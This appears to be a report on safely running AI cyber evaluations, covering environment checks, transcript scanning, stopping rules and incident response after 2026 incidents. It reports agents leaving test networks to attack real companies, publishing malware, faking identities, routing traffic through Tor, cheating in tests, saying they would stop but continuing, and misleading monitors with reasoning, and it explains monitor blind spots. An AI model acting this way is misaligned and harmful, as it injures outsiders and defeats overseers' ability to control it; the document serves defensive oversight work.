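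The tester creates new passwords and keys for the agent to find, rather than copying them from a real account, and makes sure they work only on the web server and the database. The engineer tries each one to see what it opens and repeats the connection tests with it, because Mythos 5 got online with credentials from inside the exercise. The machines should also hold none of the tester's own passwords, so that nothing the agent can steal has value outside the exercise.

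The prompt comes after these checks because it has to describe the actual environment. It lists the web server and the database as the only permitted targets and names the site for downloads. All other systems and all real people are off limits, even if they seem connected with the freight company. OpenAI notes that AISI's prompt in July lacked explicit rules for using the internet. The freight exercise's prompt also tells the agent how to stop if it can't finish. The engineer tries the stop command to make sure it works, unlike the one the early Opus 4.6 had.

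After that, a person or a script has to solve the exercise from the agent's machine, with the same prompt and restrictions, by following the intended route to the flag. AISI has added checks of this kind since July, when it gave some of its agents the wrong instructions. The machines in the exercise also have to stay available for as long as a run may last, because Anthropic's research model looked for other targets after its own targets had shut down. A second engineer should try to reach the flag by a shortcut. Such an attempt might have exposed the router fault in Zero Energy, which gave the agents a better starting position than AISI intended.

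METR recommends one small run before the full test. In the freight exercise, this would show whether the agent can reach the download site. At METR's strict level, if the tester forgets to approve an address, connections to it fail during the run and Hawk doesn't warn the tester. The agent would then lack a tool it needs, and agents that get stuck are more likely to look for a way around the rules.

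The tester repeats the checks after any change, such as a new machine, a revised prompt or a different model with its own built-in tools. Some changes are outside the tester's control. For example, somebody could register the freight company's name as a web address the day after the first check, so Irregular now says that testers need to recheck names before each run. With thousands of runs in two or three days, software has to do most of the checking. The software should also block the test when a check fails, as Hawk does when one of its strict controls is missing. Otherwise, an engineer with a launch date two days away would have to decide whether to ignore the warning.

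## How is a running test monitored?

Checks before launch can't find every fault, so testers also need to notice when a running test goes wrong. In July, AISI had no monitor designed to watch its agents as they worked. Anthropic says that live monitoring of the logs would have helped expose the open connection in Irregular's tests sooner. It also says that both companies could have reviewed their transcripts or network logs more thoroughly.

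### What testers can watch

| Signal | What it shows | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Network traffic | Which outside addresses a machine contacts, when, and how much data it sends | Usually the content, because most web traffic is encrypted |
| Commands | What the agent tells its machine to do | Whether the target is permitted, unless the monitor knows the scope |
| Transcript | Commands, results and messages in order | What a program does after the agent has planted it elsewhere |
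| Visible reasoning | Why the agent says it is acting | Actions the agent doesn't explain, or explains wrongly |
| Accounts opened outside | Posts and uploads that reach real people | Private messages, and accounts the tester doesn't know about |

AISI first learned of its July incident on the morning of 28 July, when its security monitoring flagged data leaving a test machine through Tor, a network that disguises where internet traffic comes from. AISI says the agent was using Tor to get around some of GitHub's network restrictions. Staff couldn't tell from the alert what the agent was doing. They began reviewing its activity within minutes and soon found the malicious code it had proposed to a real software project.

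In a different test, a configuration error made an agent's task impossible. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that the agent then set off an alert by running code on an outside service to try to get into AISI's own evaluation infrastructure. Ordinary security tools are better at detecting this kind of attack because it targets the organisation they protect.

Strangers sometimes notice an agent's outside accounts before the tester does. In July, a student publicly warned the maintainer about the malicious code, but the student could not have known that a government institute was running the account behind it. Victims may notice nothing. When Anthropic contacted the companies its models had broken into, the two it could reach had not detected the activity.

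A monitor's timing matters as much as what it reads. A monitor that approves each command before it runs can prevent harm, but the agent has to wait for it, and a mistaken refusal can make the model look less capable than it is. A monitor that reads along and alerts a person doesn't slow the agent down, but some harm may happen before anyone responds. Review after the run comes too late to prevent harm during that run, but reviewers can repeat the review once they know what to look for, which is how Anthropic found its fourth incident.

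The live monitoring that AISI has added since July is meant to flag or block out-of-scope actions as they happen.

### Why a hacking test is hard to monitor

An attempt to steal a password would justify an alarm on an office network, but in a cyber evaluation the tester may have asked for it. Irregular says that existing monitoring products, and most classifiers, flag most of the legitimate attacks its models carry out. AISI's technical report, as quoted in *Six results from building agent containment*, gives a similar reason for its lack of live monitoring: expected and unauthorised behaviour can both involve offensive hacking.

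A monitor needs to be told which systems each exercise allows, because the same command can be permitted against one address and a crime against another. It can still make mistakes if it identifies systems only by name. In the malicious-employee test, the real website had the same name as the fictional company, so such a monitor would have approved the attack.

Irregular says the incidents occurred in fewer than 1 in 10,000 advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of turns. Someone who read only the opening of each transcript would have seen only normal work. People could not read everything either, because one person working full time would need roughly 13 years to read the 141,006 runs in Anthropic's July review at ten minutes each.

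Automated monitors can read that much, but most of their alarms can be false when bad runs are rare. Suppose, for illustration, that a monitor catches 90% of the runs in which a model attacks a real company and wrongly flags 1% of the others. Anthropic found six bad runs in its July review. The monitor would catch about five of them and also flag 1,410 of the 141,000 clean runs, so only about 0.4% of its alarms would be real.

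| Runs | Assumed false-alarm rate | Real alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's July review (6 bad in 141,006) | 1% | 5 | 1,410 | 0.4% |
| Anthropic's July review (6 bad in 141,006) | 0.01% | 5 | 14 | 28% |
| AISI's July test (10 bad in 122) | 1% | 9 | 1 | 89% |

In all three rows, the monitor is assumed to catch 90% of bad runs. Checking the false alarms at ten minutes each would take 235 hours in the first row and a little over two hours in the second. The third row shows that a monitor with a 1% false-alarm rate would do well in a test where bad runs are common. But testers want bad runs to be rare, so when a test is set up better, a larger share of its alarms will be false.

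A monitor that judges single actions needs a much lower error rate. If it wrongly flags one legitimate action in 10,000, and its mistakes are independent, it will raise a false alarm in about 5% of 500-action runs.

A tester could make the alarms more accurate by flagging any broken rule, since models break rules often. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports that GPT-5.4 cheated in 14.1% of its runs in AISI's cyber tests. But most of those alarms would probably be for actions like looking up a solution online or probing the scoring software, and the tester would still have to search them for the few that involved an attack on an outsider.

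### Watching for connections instead of attacks

If a test should be offline, the tester can use a much simpler method and set an alarm for any connection to an outside address. No machine in the exercise has a reason to make one, so any such connection is a fault, whatever the agent is doing. Attacks on the practice network don't trigger the alarm, even if they continue for hundreds of turns. All of Anthropic's bad runs would have triggered it, because a model can't break into a company over the internet without connecting to it.

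The alarm would probably also have gone off in runs where the model did no harm. Those alarms would still have been correct, because the isolation had failed in those runs too. Fixing the fault after the first alarm would have protected everyone attacked in later runs. There would still be some false alarms, mostly from background programs such as software updaters. The tester can find these programs in a trial run and switch them off.

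The tester has to watch every machine in the exercise because two of Anthropic's models went online through the machines they were attacking. An alarm for outside connections misses web searches that run on the developer's own servers, and it may miss an agent that escapes through a permitted route, as OpenAI's models did before they reached Hugging Face. The alarm is useful even on a network that blocks outside connections, since repeated blocked attempts suggest that an agent is trying to get out.

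This alarm would have been of little use in AISI's July test. The agents were allowed to go online and download tools, so connecting to GitHub was normal. The attack on the software project also went through GitHub, and encryption would hide much of the difference from anyone watching only the traffic. Tor stood out because the test gave the agent no obvious reason to use it. An agent that kept to ordinary web connections might have carried on for longer.

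A tester who allows internet access can watch for less common actions, such as opening an account, sending an email or uploading a file. These actions are visible in the agent's commands even when encryption hides them in the network traffic. A monitor that watches for them might have caught Mythos 5 when it began to create false identities, but it would also flag an agent that signs up for a service to download a tool. If the tester sets a list of approved sites, the connection alarm becomes useful again, because any attempt to reach another site is unexpected.

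### How long detection took

Detection time is how long it takes somebody to notice an incident after the first harmful action, and containment time is how long it then takes for the activity to stop. In 2026, the testers and developers took much longer to detect incidents than to contain them.

| Incident | Began | Detected | How | Containment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's first three | April, for the earliest | 23–24 July | Search of stored transcripts | Anthropic stopped all cyber evaluations on 23 July |
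| Anthropic's fourth | January | After 30 July | Wider search of stored transcripts | The run had ended months earlier |
| AISI's | 25 July | 28 July | Alert about network traffic | AISI ended all runs within an hour of the alert |

The earliest of Anthropic's first three incidents therefore went undetected for 12 to 16 weeks, and the fourth for at least six months. Gemini's break-ins happened in May, and Anthropic says Irregular didn't know about the open connection until late July, at least seven weeks later.

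Anthropic began its search on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face, and had found three incidents by the next day. No alarm had prompted the search, although the evidence had been in the transcripts for months. A weekly search of the same kind would probably have found the first incident in April, before most of the others happened.

AISI's three days look good by comparison, but AISI says that general security monitoring detected the traffic after the fact, and that a monitor built for the evaluation could have flagged or blocked the behaviour sooner. The timeline of the worst run, which Willison reproduces from the technical report, covers 34.5 hours.

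Containment also had different effects in the two cases. AISI's agents were still running, so ending the runs stopped them from contacting anyone else. The Anthropic runs in which incidents occurred had finished long before, so stopping its evaluations could only prevent new incidents.

Even a nightly search of transcripts would have been too slow for some victims, because it would have found Mythos 5's malicious package only after other systems had installed it and PyPI had removed it. An alarm on the first outside connection would have gone off earlier, because the model spent most of its run trying to open an account. The rules on stopping a test should cover what happens when such an alarm goes off.

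### Automated transcript review

Testing organisations began using language models to read transcripts mainly so that they could check their test results. AISI staff write in *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* (2025) that a success rate alone doesn't show how much better an agent might do with more preparation. AISI adds that bugs can make a model look less capable than it is.

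The programs that do this reading are called scanners. A scanner can be a simple text search or can give a language model the transcript and a question about it. Inspect Scout, a free tool that AISI developed with the company Meridian Labs, can run scanners on thousands of transcripts in parallel, according to AISI's *A pipeline for transcript analysis using Inspect Scout*. AISI's documentation describes scanning during an evaluation and afterwards, using stored logs. METR's *Running scans* describes a similar function in Hawk.

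The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2025) built a tool that looks for cheating by giving each transcript to three language models, along with information about the task and examples of cheating. The tool averages the models' confidence scores, and CAISI reported cases that scored 5 or more. People checked every case of successful cheating before CAISI published it, but CAISI warns that the tool may have missed others.

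While developing the tool, CAISI found it useful to start with "overzealous" reviewers and then reduce the false alarms by hand. This is sensible for studying old transcripts, where a false alarm takes a few minutes to read. In a live test two days before a launch, the same setting could overwhelm the people who have to respond to the alarms.

The best published error rate is for a much easier task, detecting refusals in capture-the-flag exercises. *Seven Simple Steps for Log Analysis in AI Systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026) describes a scanner that first searched for words such as "sorry" and "dangerous", and missed refusals that used other wording. A language model did far better, with an F1 score of 0.998 on 400 transcripts that a researcher had labelled. A score of 1 would mean that it caught every refusal and raised no false alarms. The paper names two different models at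 this point, so it is unclear which one achieved the score.

That result is weak evidence of how well a scanner would find attacks on outsiders, because a refusal is usually easy to recognise, while an attack on a real company can look like the assigned task. The sample is also too small for such a rare event. By a standard calculation, a scanner that raised no false alarms on 400 clean transcripts could still raise them on up to 0.75% of clean transcripts. A tester would need about 30,000 clean transcripts without a false alarm to be confident that the rate was below 0.01%.

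AISI's monitor for cheating reads a model's reasoning and actions in cyber evaluations, and labels both whole runs and single actions. AISI revised it several times to reduce false alarms, then tested it on cheating that people had already identified, to estimate how much it missed. AISI does not give this estimate in its discussion of the results, but treats its cheating rates as lower bounds.

It is hard to measure how many cases a scanner misses when there are so few to find. Dubois and colleagues recommend reading a sample of the transcripts that the scanner did not flag. This works for common behaviour such as refusals. But if a scanner had missed all six of Anthropic's bad runs, a random sample of 1,000 transcripts would have had only about a 4% chance of including one. For rare behaviour, Dubois and colleagues suggest first running a broader scanner, such as one that flags any use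 of the internet, and then reading the transcripts it flags.

Another way to test a monitor is to write transcripts that contain a harmful action and check whether the monitor flags them. *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic do this for the monitors that review their internal agents, but finds that the companies publish too little about the results. Testers can produce as many cases as they need this way, but only of attacks that somebody has thought of. They are likely to miss unexpected behavior, such as a model searching for free phone numbers so that it can publish malware.

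Long transcripts are also harder to scan, because language models tend to overlook details in the middle of a long text. Dubois and colleagues consider it an open question how quickly scanners get worse as transcripts grow, and they recommend splitting transcripts into smaller parts. In a hacking test, each part then has to include the list of permitted targets so that the scanner can tell whether an attack is allowed.

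A scanner also can't find incidents in transcripts it never receives, which is how Anthropic missed its fourth incident in July. A search for incidents should include incomplete runs, because an attack can end in a crash or, as with Mythos 5, a timeout. Dubois and colleagues discard these runs before their analysis, which is reasonable for counting refusals.

### What a model's reasoning leaves out

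Visible reasoning can explain otherwise ambiguous actions. In AISI's July incident, it showed that Mythos 5 had meant its second account to look independent.

But AISI found that models frequently cheated without mentioning it in their reasoning. Opus 4.7, which controls how much reasoning it writes, rarely wrote any for the specific action that AISI classified as cheating. Testers may also be unable to see a model's full reasoning, which is why AISI left GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 out of this analysis.

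When Järviniemi and colleagues replayed the July attack, between 11% and 57% of the runs that continued it contained explicit reasoning about harm to real people or systems, depending on the model. A monitor that searched only for such reasoning would therefore have missed between 43% and 89% of a model's attacks.

A model's reasoning can also mislead a monitor. Järviniemi and colleagues report that the monitor Anthropic uses to review transcripts afterwards would probably not have flagged Mythos 5's behaviour in Anthropic's own incident, because the model's invalid arguments would have seemed to justify it. For example, if the model writes "this registry is simulated", a monitor may treat the upload as harmless.

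Asking the model afterwards is no more reliable. In AISI's cheating study, models didn't consistently admit what they had done, and they described it as wrong less than half the time. Some may have misunderstood the rules, but a tester learns little from their answers either way.

A monitor might do better if it judged the evidence without reading the model's explanation. In Anthropic's experiments, separate copies of Mythos 5 recognised most of the real systems from its incident as real when they saw the results out of context. But a useful monitor would also have to recognise simulated systems as simulated, because if it called many of them real, it would raise false alarms throughout realistic exercises.

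## When should a test be stopped, and by whom?

An alarm protects outsiders only if somebody acts on it. In July 2026, AISI, Anthropic and Irregular each halted tests because models had acted, or might have acted, against real companies or people. AISI and Anthropic had to decide how much testing to stop while they still knew little about what had happened.

### The halts of 2026

AISI received the alert about Tor traffic on the morning of 28 July. When staff found the malicious code, the institute treated it as a security incident, halted the related tests and cut off its own staff's access to the most capable models. Within an hour of the alert, it had ended every run and isolated the machines involved.

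On 23 July, Anthropic began searching its transcripts and stopped all cyber evaluations because it had signs that Claude might have reached the internet. It did not identify the three incidents until the next day. If the suspicion had been wrong, Anthropic would have lost about a day of testing.

Irregular paused the affected evaluations after Anthropic told it about the incidents on 27 July. According to OpenAI, Irregular told it two days later that OpenAI's models had also been involved in an incident. Anthropic's halt covered only its own models, so Irregular could have gone on testing other developers' models in the same environment for four more days, though it is unclear whether it did.

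Some halts extended to training as well as testing. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* reports that OpenAI paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding it for succeeding at tasks, while the company strengthened its safeguards. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that Anthropic paused some of its riskier training for several weeks.

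AISI's incident report, Anthropic's July report and OpenAI's account of Irregular's pause mention no stopping rule set before the tests began. The three organisations may have had internal rules, and AISI's fast response suggests its security team had a procedure for incidents. But outsiders can't compare what the organisations did with what they had planned.

On 4 August, OpenAI promised to review how it sets expectations for stop conditions in outside tests. It also planned to bring together national AI institutes, independent evaluators and other developers within weeks to strengthen shared practices. It isn't clear whether the review has produced any stop conditions or whether the meetings took place. In a later policy statement, OpenAI said it had clearer rules for when to escalate concerns and would slow or stop work on systems it couldn't sufficiently safeguard. That commitment covers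 OpenAI's own development work and doesn't specify which event should end an outside test.

Anthropic published a more specific stop condition on 31 August. The company asks testers to run a monitor that has been given the scope of the exercise. If a run goes outside that scope, the monitor should alert a person and end the exercise.

### What penetration testers agree in advance

Penetration testers worked out much of this long ago, because their authorised break-ins can also damage real systems. Before a test, the tester and the client sign rules of engagement, a document that authorises certain activities and sets limits on them. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) includes a template in its *Technical Guide to Information Security Testing and Assessment* (SP 800-115, 2008). Under the template, the parties set out criteria for halting the test, the chain of command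 during an incident, and a process for resuming. SC Media also lists written stop conditions among the things security teams already know how to agree on.

Testers of AI models can copy the document, but they can't rely on it in the way human penetration testers do. A human penetration tester who comes across a stranger's customer records can recognise the problem, stop and phone the client. Opus 4.7 identified the data it was reading as real users' data and carried on. One tester may have hundreds of agents running at once, with nobody directing each step, so software has to apply part of the rule.

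Another difficulty, according to SC Media, is that such agreements assume the test environment works as both sides think it does. A clause such as "stop if the agent leaves the test network" has no effect if nobody knows the network is open. The tester also has to measure the event the clause describes.

### What should trigger a stop

Software can stop a test without human approval when the trigger is clear. For example, detecting a successful connection to a forbidden address requires no judgement about what the agent intended. A failure of the monitoring or logging should also stop the test, because nobody would notice what happened next.

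Other events need a person's judgement. An agent may write that its target looks real even though the target is a well-made part of the exercise. It may attack an unlisted machine, which could be a stranger's computer or one that an engineer added and forgot to record. Software can pause the run in such cases, but somebody who knows the exercise has to decide whether to resume it.

Misuse classifiers like those on Anthropic's released models are a poor trigger for stopping a hacking test, because they would end nearly every test before it produced a result. Anthropic applied the classifiers from three models to the transcripts of its first three incidents. In every case, they triggered within the first 7,000 tokens, probably because the instructions described an attack exercise. When Anthropic scored only the models' actions, each classifier still flagged more than 40% of the turns, many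 of them from before the model had reached the internet.

For its own tests, Anthropic built a narrower classifier. It looks for a model that aggressively probes its test environment, tries to escape, or unexpectedly gets internet access. When it finds one, it blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. Anthropic says this kind of monitor reliably catches the behaviour seen in its incidents, but gives no detection rate. Anthropic built the monitor after the incidents, so the result doesn't show how well it would catch a new kind of attack.

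Ending the task is safer than only blocking the action, because an agent may try again. Anthropic's programming tool, Claude Code, has an automatic mode that blocks a dangerous action but lets the agent choose another. In a small number of replays, Mythos 5 often responded to a block by trying something similar, while Opus 4.7 generally gave up its attack on the real company. After three blocks in a row, Claude Code asks the user what to do. A tester could use the same threshold for an agent that repeatedly tries and fails to make forbidden connections.

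### How fast, and how much

Even a person who responds within an hour, which is fast, can be too late to stop an agent. Anthropic's incident runs each lasted roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work, and Mythos 5 took about 1,880 actions in its run, so it averaged between 55 and 190 actions an hour. In the Opus 4.7 run that Anthropic studied most closely, the model began downloading the email addresses of the real company's users 25 actions after it found the company. At that run's average pace, those 25 actions took between 7 and 25 minutes.

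An earlier trigger gives people more time to stop a test. Mythos 5 reached the real internet at about action 30 but didn't publish its malicious package until about action 1,400. Even at the fastest average pace consistent with Anthropic's figures, more than seven hours passed in between. If the first outside connection had raised an alarm, a person could have stopped the attack without hurrying. If the alarm had come only with the upload, an hour's delay in responding would have let the package run on all 15 systems that installed it.

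The tester also has to decide whether to stop one run, the whole evaluation, or all work with the model. The tester should stop everything that shares the fault. An open connection affects every run in the environment, including runs for other customers, so stopping only the run that exposed it would leave the rest online. In Anthropic's first incident, four separate runs attacked the same company through the same kind of opening.

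If a model misuses a connection that is working as intended, it may do the same in other tests, so it made sense for AISI to disable access to its most capable models. AISI was also right to end every run, because some agents had left accounts and instructions online for others to use.

A tester can halt the right runs only if it knows which ones shared the faulty setting. SC Media proposes a dated record for every run that lists the version of the test environment, the network rules actually in force, the permitted targets, the model and its safeguards, and whether other customers shared the environment. The record should also include where the tester keeps the evidence. Without such records, staff would have to reconstruct each run's history by hand before they knew which runs to stop.

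### Who may give the order

The developer and the tester each control only part of a running test. The developer usually runs the model on its own servers and can cut off the tester's access, which stops the agent from issuing new commands. But programs the agent has already started can keep running on the tester's machines, so the tester has to isolate those machines as well. GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, set up a server at AISI that was meant to be reachable from the internet, and OpenAI says this infrastructure was removed when the evaluation ended.

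The tester and the developer should each be able to stop the test without the other's consent, because the tester sees the network traffic first and the developer may learn from another tester that a model is behaving dangerously. The engineer on duty also needs this authority. AISI's alert came in the morning, but agents run through the night, and a senior manager may be asleep when an alarm goes off.

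An outside tester may hesitate to stop a test. NPR reported that outside evaluators work without a uniform set of rules and in a lopsided relationship with the companies they assess. A tester who halts a test two days before a launch may worry that the developer won't invite it back, particularly if the developer also pays for the work. A written rule makes the decision easier to defend, since the developer agreed to the stop condition before either side knew what the consequences of stopping would be.

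Restarting a test should require more people to agree than stopping it, because a mistaken restart can harm outsiders, while a mistaken stop just wastes time. Anthropic had a related problem in its training. Automated monitors flagged faulty practice tasks, but human reviewers sometimes dismissed the warnings as false alarms, so some of the tasks stayed in use longer than they should have. Anthropic is now tightening the criteria for dismissing a warning.

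### An example rule

The table below is an illustration and doesn't come from any organisation's published rules. It applies to the exercise with the invented freight company, in which the agent starts on one machine, has to break into a web server and a database, and may download tools from one approved site.

| Part of the rule | Illustrative wording |
|---|---|
| Automatic stop | Software cuts the network and ends all runs if any machine connects to an unapproved outside address, or if monitoring or logging fails. |
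| Pause for judgement | Software pauses a run if the agent tries three forbidden connections in a row, uploads anything to the download site, loses contact with its target, or writes that a target may be real. The duty engineer has 15 minutes to decide. If the engineer doesn't decide, the run ends. |
| Wider halt | If a second run of the same model goes out of scope, the tester stops all its runs of that model and tells the developer. |
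| Authority | The duty engineer, the tester's head of security and the developer's named contact can each order a stop alone. |
| Speed | Software acts before the next command runs. After an order from a person, the tester isolates the machines and the developer suspends access to the model within 15 minutes. |
| Evidence | The tester copies the machines before it resets them, and keeps the transcripts, network logs, settings and prompts, including those of unfinished runs. |
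| Restart | The tester explains the cause, shows that the repair works and searches earlier runs for the same fault. One person from each organisation, neither of whom built the test, must approve the restart. |

The rule treats a successful forbidden connection more severely than a failed attempt. An agent may try to look something up online without meaning any harm, and if the network blocks the attempt, no outsider is at risk. A successful connection shows that the barrier has a hole, which every other agent in the environment could use.

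The case for pausing a test when a model can't reach its target comes from Anthropic's incidents, in which two models looked elsewhere when this happened. An engineer who restored the target or ended the run at that point would have removed the models' reason to look elsewhere.

### Stopping too readily, and too late

A tester that cuts runs short may underestimate a dangerous model. OpenAI notes in its guidance on outside evaluations that a claim about a model's capability is only as strong as the effort to bring that capability out, including the budget the model gets. Some models keep making progress until the budget runs out, so a run stopped at the first doubtful action may not show everything the model can do.

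The tester can limit this error by reporting stopped runs separately. Suppose a model completes 30 of 100 runs, fails 50, and is stopped in the other 20. The success rate is 30% if the tester counts the stopped runs as failures and 37.5% if it leaves them out. If all 20 would have succeeded, the rate would have been 50%. The stopped runs aren't a random sample, because the most persistent agents may be both the most likely to succeed and the most likely to break the rules. A developer deciding on safeguards should therefore consider the whole range from 30% to 50%.

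Frequent stops also use up scarce time. If a monitor raises a false alarm in 1% of 3,000 runs, halting the whole evaluation for an hour each time could take up 30 of the 48 to 72 hours that Irregular usually has. Engineers would soon want to switch the monitor off. This is a good reason to halt the whole evaluation only for events that are unlikely to be false alarms, such as an outside connection, and to stop a single run when the evidence is less clear.

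Stopping a test also prevents testers from learning what the agent would have done next. Replays can recover some of this evidence. Anthropic's replays were less realistic than the original runs, but they let the company study the behaviour without exposing anyone else to it.

In training, a stop may also teach the model to avoid whatever triggered it. When Anthropic adapted its classifier for training, it changed the design to give the model less incentive to evade the monitoring. An ordinary evaluation doesn't carry this risk, since the tester isn't training the model on the results, but a developer who later reused the exercise for training would have to consider it.

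Stopping a test too late can harm people who never agreed to it. A stranger may lose data, as the company that Opus 4.7 attacked did. If the tester stops too early, it loses some runs or a few days, and the developer may have to postpone a launch. When the evidence is balanced, the tester should stop, because it can repeat a lost run but may not be able to restore a stranger's deleted account.

### Can a model's own decision to stop count as a safeguard?

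Anthropic's research model stopped its attack when it recognised a real company, but it did so in only 5.5% of replays from that point. When Anthropic ran eight other models from the same point, Claude Mythos 5.1 stopped in about 14% of replays, Mythos 5 in under 1%, and the other six in none. These eight models were continuing another model's work, which may have affected the results, but no model stopped often enough for a tester to rely on it.

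If a model's decisions about whether to continue are independent of one another, even a small chance of stopping at each one means it will probably stop eventually. But if earlier decisions influence later ones, a model that has already justified continuing in its reasoning may go on indefinitely. Anthropic doesn't know which case is closer to the truth.

Testers can't rely on a model's promise to stop. Anthropic asked the research model 300 times, at various points, whether it would continue if it knew for certain that its target was real. It answered no 225 times, but in 210 of those cases it continued anyway, usually by arguing that the target was simulated or by narrowing its plan. When Mythos 5 admitted that its actions might cause harm, Anthropic asked why it was continuing. The model stopped or scaled back in only 7% of cases and withdrew the admission in 56%.

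The research model did stop reliably when it accepted that the target was real. In another experiment, Anthropic wrote into the model's reasoning that the target was real, and the model stopped in every replay. Its weakness was in recognising this fact, which a monitor or a person can supply. Testers could therefore tell a paused agent plainly that the target is a real company outside the exercise. They should still close the connection first, because the agent may look for another target.

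It also helps to give the model an exit command that ends the task without a penalty. When Anthropic had offered one, the research model always gave up soon after losing its target. But when Anthropic replayed a later point, where the model was already debating whether the internet was real, it used the exit within ten turns only 40% of the time. The exit works best if the model knows about it before it gets into difficulty. The software should also alert a person when an exit command fails. The early Opus 4.6 tried to give up eight times, and an alert after the first attempt could have ended the run before the model attacked anyone.

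A model could misuse the option to exit a test to hide an ability or avoid a hard task, so the tester has to count the runs that end this way separately. With that precaution, an exit option can reduce the number of agents that misbehave. It can't replace a closed network, because the agents that most need to be stopped won't use it.

### How Anthropic restarted its tests

By 31 August, 39 days after the halt, Anthropic had resumed its own cyber evaluations and those run by outside testers. It had concluded that it relied largely on a single layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment, and had added others before restarting.

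For its in-house tests, Anthropic introduced the classifier that ends a task automatically. It moved high-risk cyber sandboxes to stronger isolation and had pre-release models try to break out, to find and repair weaknesses. It also searched the transcripts of recent internal evaluations. In tests that used its own sandbox software, it found no case in which a model had broken through the barrier to reach something forbidden. It did find several misconfigurations that models had used, though none had led to a break-in elsewhere. Anthropic was still working on these when it announced that the tests were running again.

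Anthropic asked every organisation that tests its pre-release models with reduced cyber safeguards to commit to a set of practices, including the scope monitor. Tests should run without internet access by default, and the tester should verify this before every evaluation. The prompt should state the limits as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", rather than as claims about the environment, which may be false. If a test needs the internet, Anthropic works with the tester to find out whether they can reliably detect and halt a run that goes out of scope, and the agent may go online only if they can.

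The tester should also ask the model under test to look for weaknesses in the sandbox and then try to escape. Humans must supervise the attempt closely, and it should take place offline, ideally inside a second sandbox. The tester instructs the model to stop and report if it gets out, but the second sandbox is more dependable than this instruction because the models in the replays rarely stopped by themselves.

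These practices cover the trigger for ending a run better than the rest of a stopping rule. They leave out who may halt a whole evaluation, what evidence the tester must keep, and what the tester must show before restarting.

Anthropic restarted its training in stages. Most of it had resumed by the end of August, but some high-risk training environments remained paused until people could review them, and others until an improved classifier was ready. A testing organisation could likewise restart its offline exercises first and those with internet access last.

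### Why a clean trial proves little

Before fully restarting a test, a tester may want to run a trial to see whether anything goes wrong. A clean trial can be misleading, because a rare fault usually won't appear in it.

If each run independently has the same chance, *p*, of ending in an incident, the chance that *n* runs all pass without one is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this chance to 5% and solving for *p* gives about 3/*n*, the highest rate still reasonably consistent with a clean trial. Statisticians call this the rule of three. After 500 clean runs, the tester can be 95% confident only that the rate is below 0.6%. At a rate just under that limit, a full evaluation of 3,000 runs would produce about 18 incidents.

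The table applies the calculation to the rate Anthropic reported in July (6 in 141,006) and the rate AISI found in its test (10 in 122).

| Clean runs in the trial | Rates it excludes | Chance of a clean trial at Anthropic's rate | Chance of a clean trial at AISI's rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | Above about 6% | 99.8% | 1.4% |
| 500 | Above 0.6% | 98% | Practically zero |
| 3,000 | Above 0.1% | 88% | Practically zero |
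| 70,500 | Above 0.004% | 5% | Practically zero |

A trial of 500 runs would very probably expose a problem as common as AISI's, but it would miss one as rare as Anthropic's about 98% of the time, even if the tester had fixed nothing. To rule out Anthropic's rate, the tester would need about 70,500 clean runs, which would take about ten weeks at 3,000 runs every three days.

The uncertainty is larger than the table shows. If the monitor catches only half of all incidents, 500 runs without an alarm rule out only incident rates above about 1.2%. Agents that share accounts or messages, as AISI's did, aren't independent. The result also applies only to the model and exercise tested, because a new model may be more persistent or better at finding a way out.

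The same limits apply to the escape attempts that Anthropic recommends. If a model fails to escape in all 50 attempts, its true success rate could still be almost 6%. Anthropic advises testers to spend a long time on these attempts before an evaluation, because the evaluation itself may include thousands of runs.

A tester can learn more from a few direct tests of the repair than from 500 clean runs, which may never include the event the stopping rule was written for. If the fault was an open connection, an engineer can repeat the connection checks made before launch, then open a forbidden connection to an address the tester owns. The engineer can then check that the software ends the run, the alert reaches the person on duty, and that person can shut down the remaining runs in the time allowed.

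## What must happen after a test causes harm?

Stopping a test protects people the agent hasn't reached yet, but it doesn't help a company whose data the agent has already copied. The tester and the developer still have to preserve the evidence, notify the victims, warn the tester's other customers who used the same faulty environment, search past runs, publish what happened and submit to outside review. They should preserve the evidence first because every later step depends on it. They should tell victims before the public, since victims may still need to change stolen passwords.

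In October 2026, three US agencies published voluntary practices that help determine which events call for this work. According to The National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*, the agencies define a "control incident" as an agent taking significant actions that nobody instructed and that break the operator's stated or implied limits. AISI's July test would count, even though its prompt never said what the agents could do online. The agencies call an event a "near-miss" if it didn't become an incident but carried a foreseeable risk of one. Accidentally leaving agents online during a test would probably qualify, even if none of them attacked anyone.

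### Preserving the evidence

The tester has to copy the machines and settings before repairing a faulty environment, because the repair can destroy evidence of what was wrong. The same applies to evidence outside the test. AISI worked with GitHub to remove the malicious code and fake accounts its agents had left on the site. This protected other users, but somebody needed to copy the evidence first.

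Transcripts aren't enough by themselves. METR investigated OpenAI's break-in at Hugging Face, and noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident* reports that 7% of the transcripts METR examined were faked. A reviewer is more likely to notice this with records the agent can't change, such as network logs on a separate machine.

Victims usually have fewer means to investigate. Lowenstein Sandler, a US law firm, points out that in both the OpenAI and the Anthropic cases, the party that caused the harm held the main record of it and examined that record only after an outside event prompted it to. Hugging Face recovered about 17,600 of the agents' actions, according to SC Media. But The Record's *Anthropic says its AI hacked real-world companies in three incidents* reports that when Hugging Face staff tried to analyse the attack with leading AI models, the models' safety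 filters blocked the work. The staff had to run an openly downloadable model on their own machines instead.

A tester could spare a victim much of this effort by handing over the relevant part of the transcript. Irregular wants organisations to agree in advance how to share such evidence. That is sensible because a transcript from an unreleased model contains the developer's confidential information, and a victim shouldn't have to wait while lawyers negotiate over it.

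### Telling the victims

Anthropic identified its first three incidents on Friday 24 July and notified the affected organisations the following Monday. It reached two of the three, and neither had detected the intrusion. It was still trying to reach the third when it published its report on 30 July. It also gave PyPI's operators technical details of the malicious package. By 9 September, it had notified everyone affected by all four incidents.

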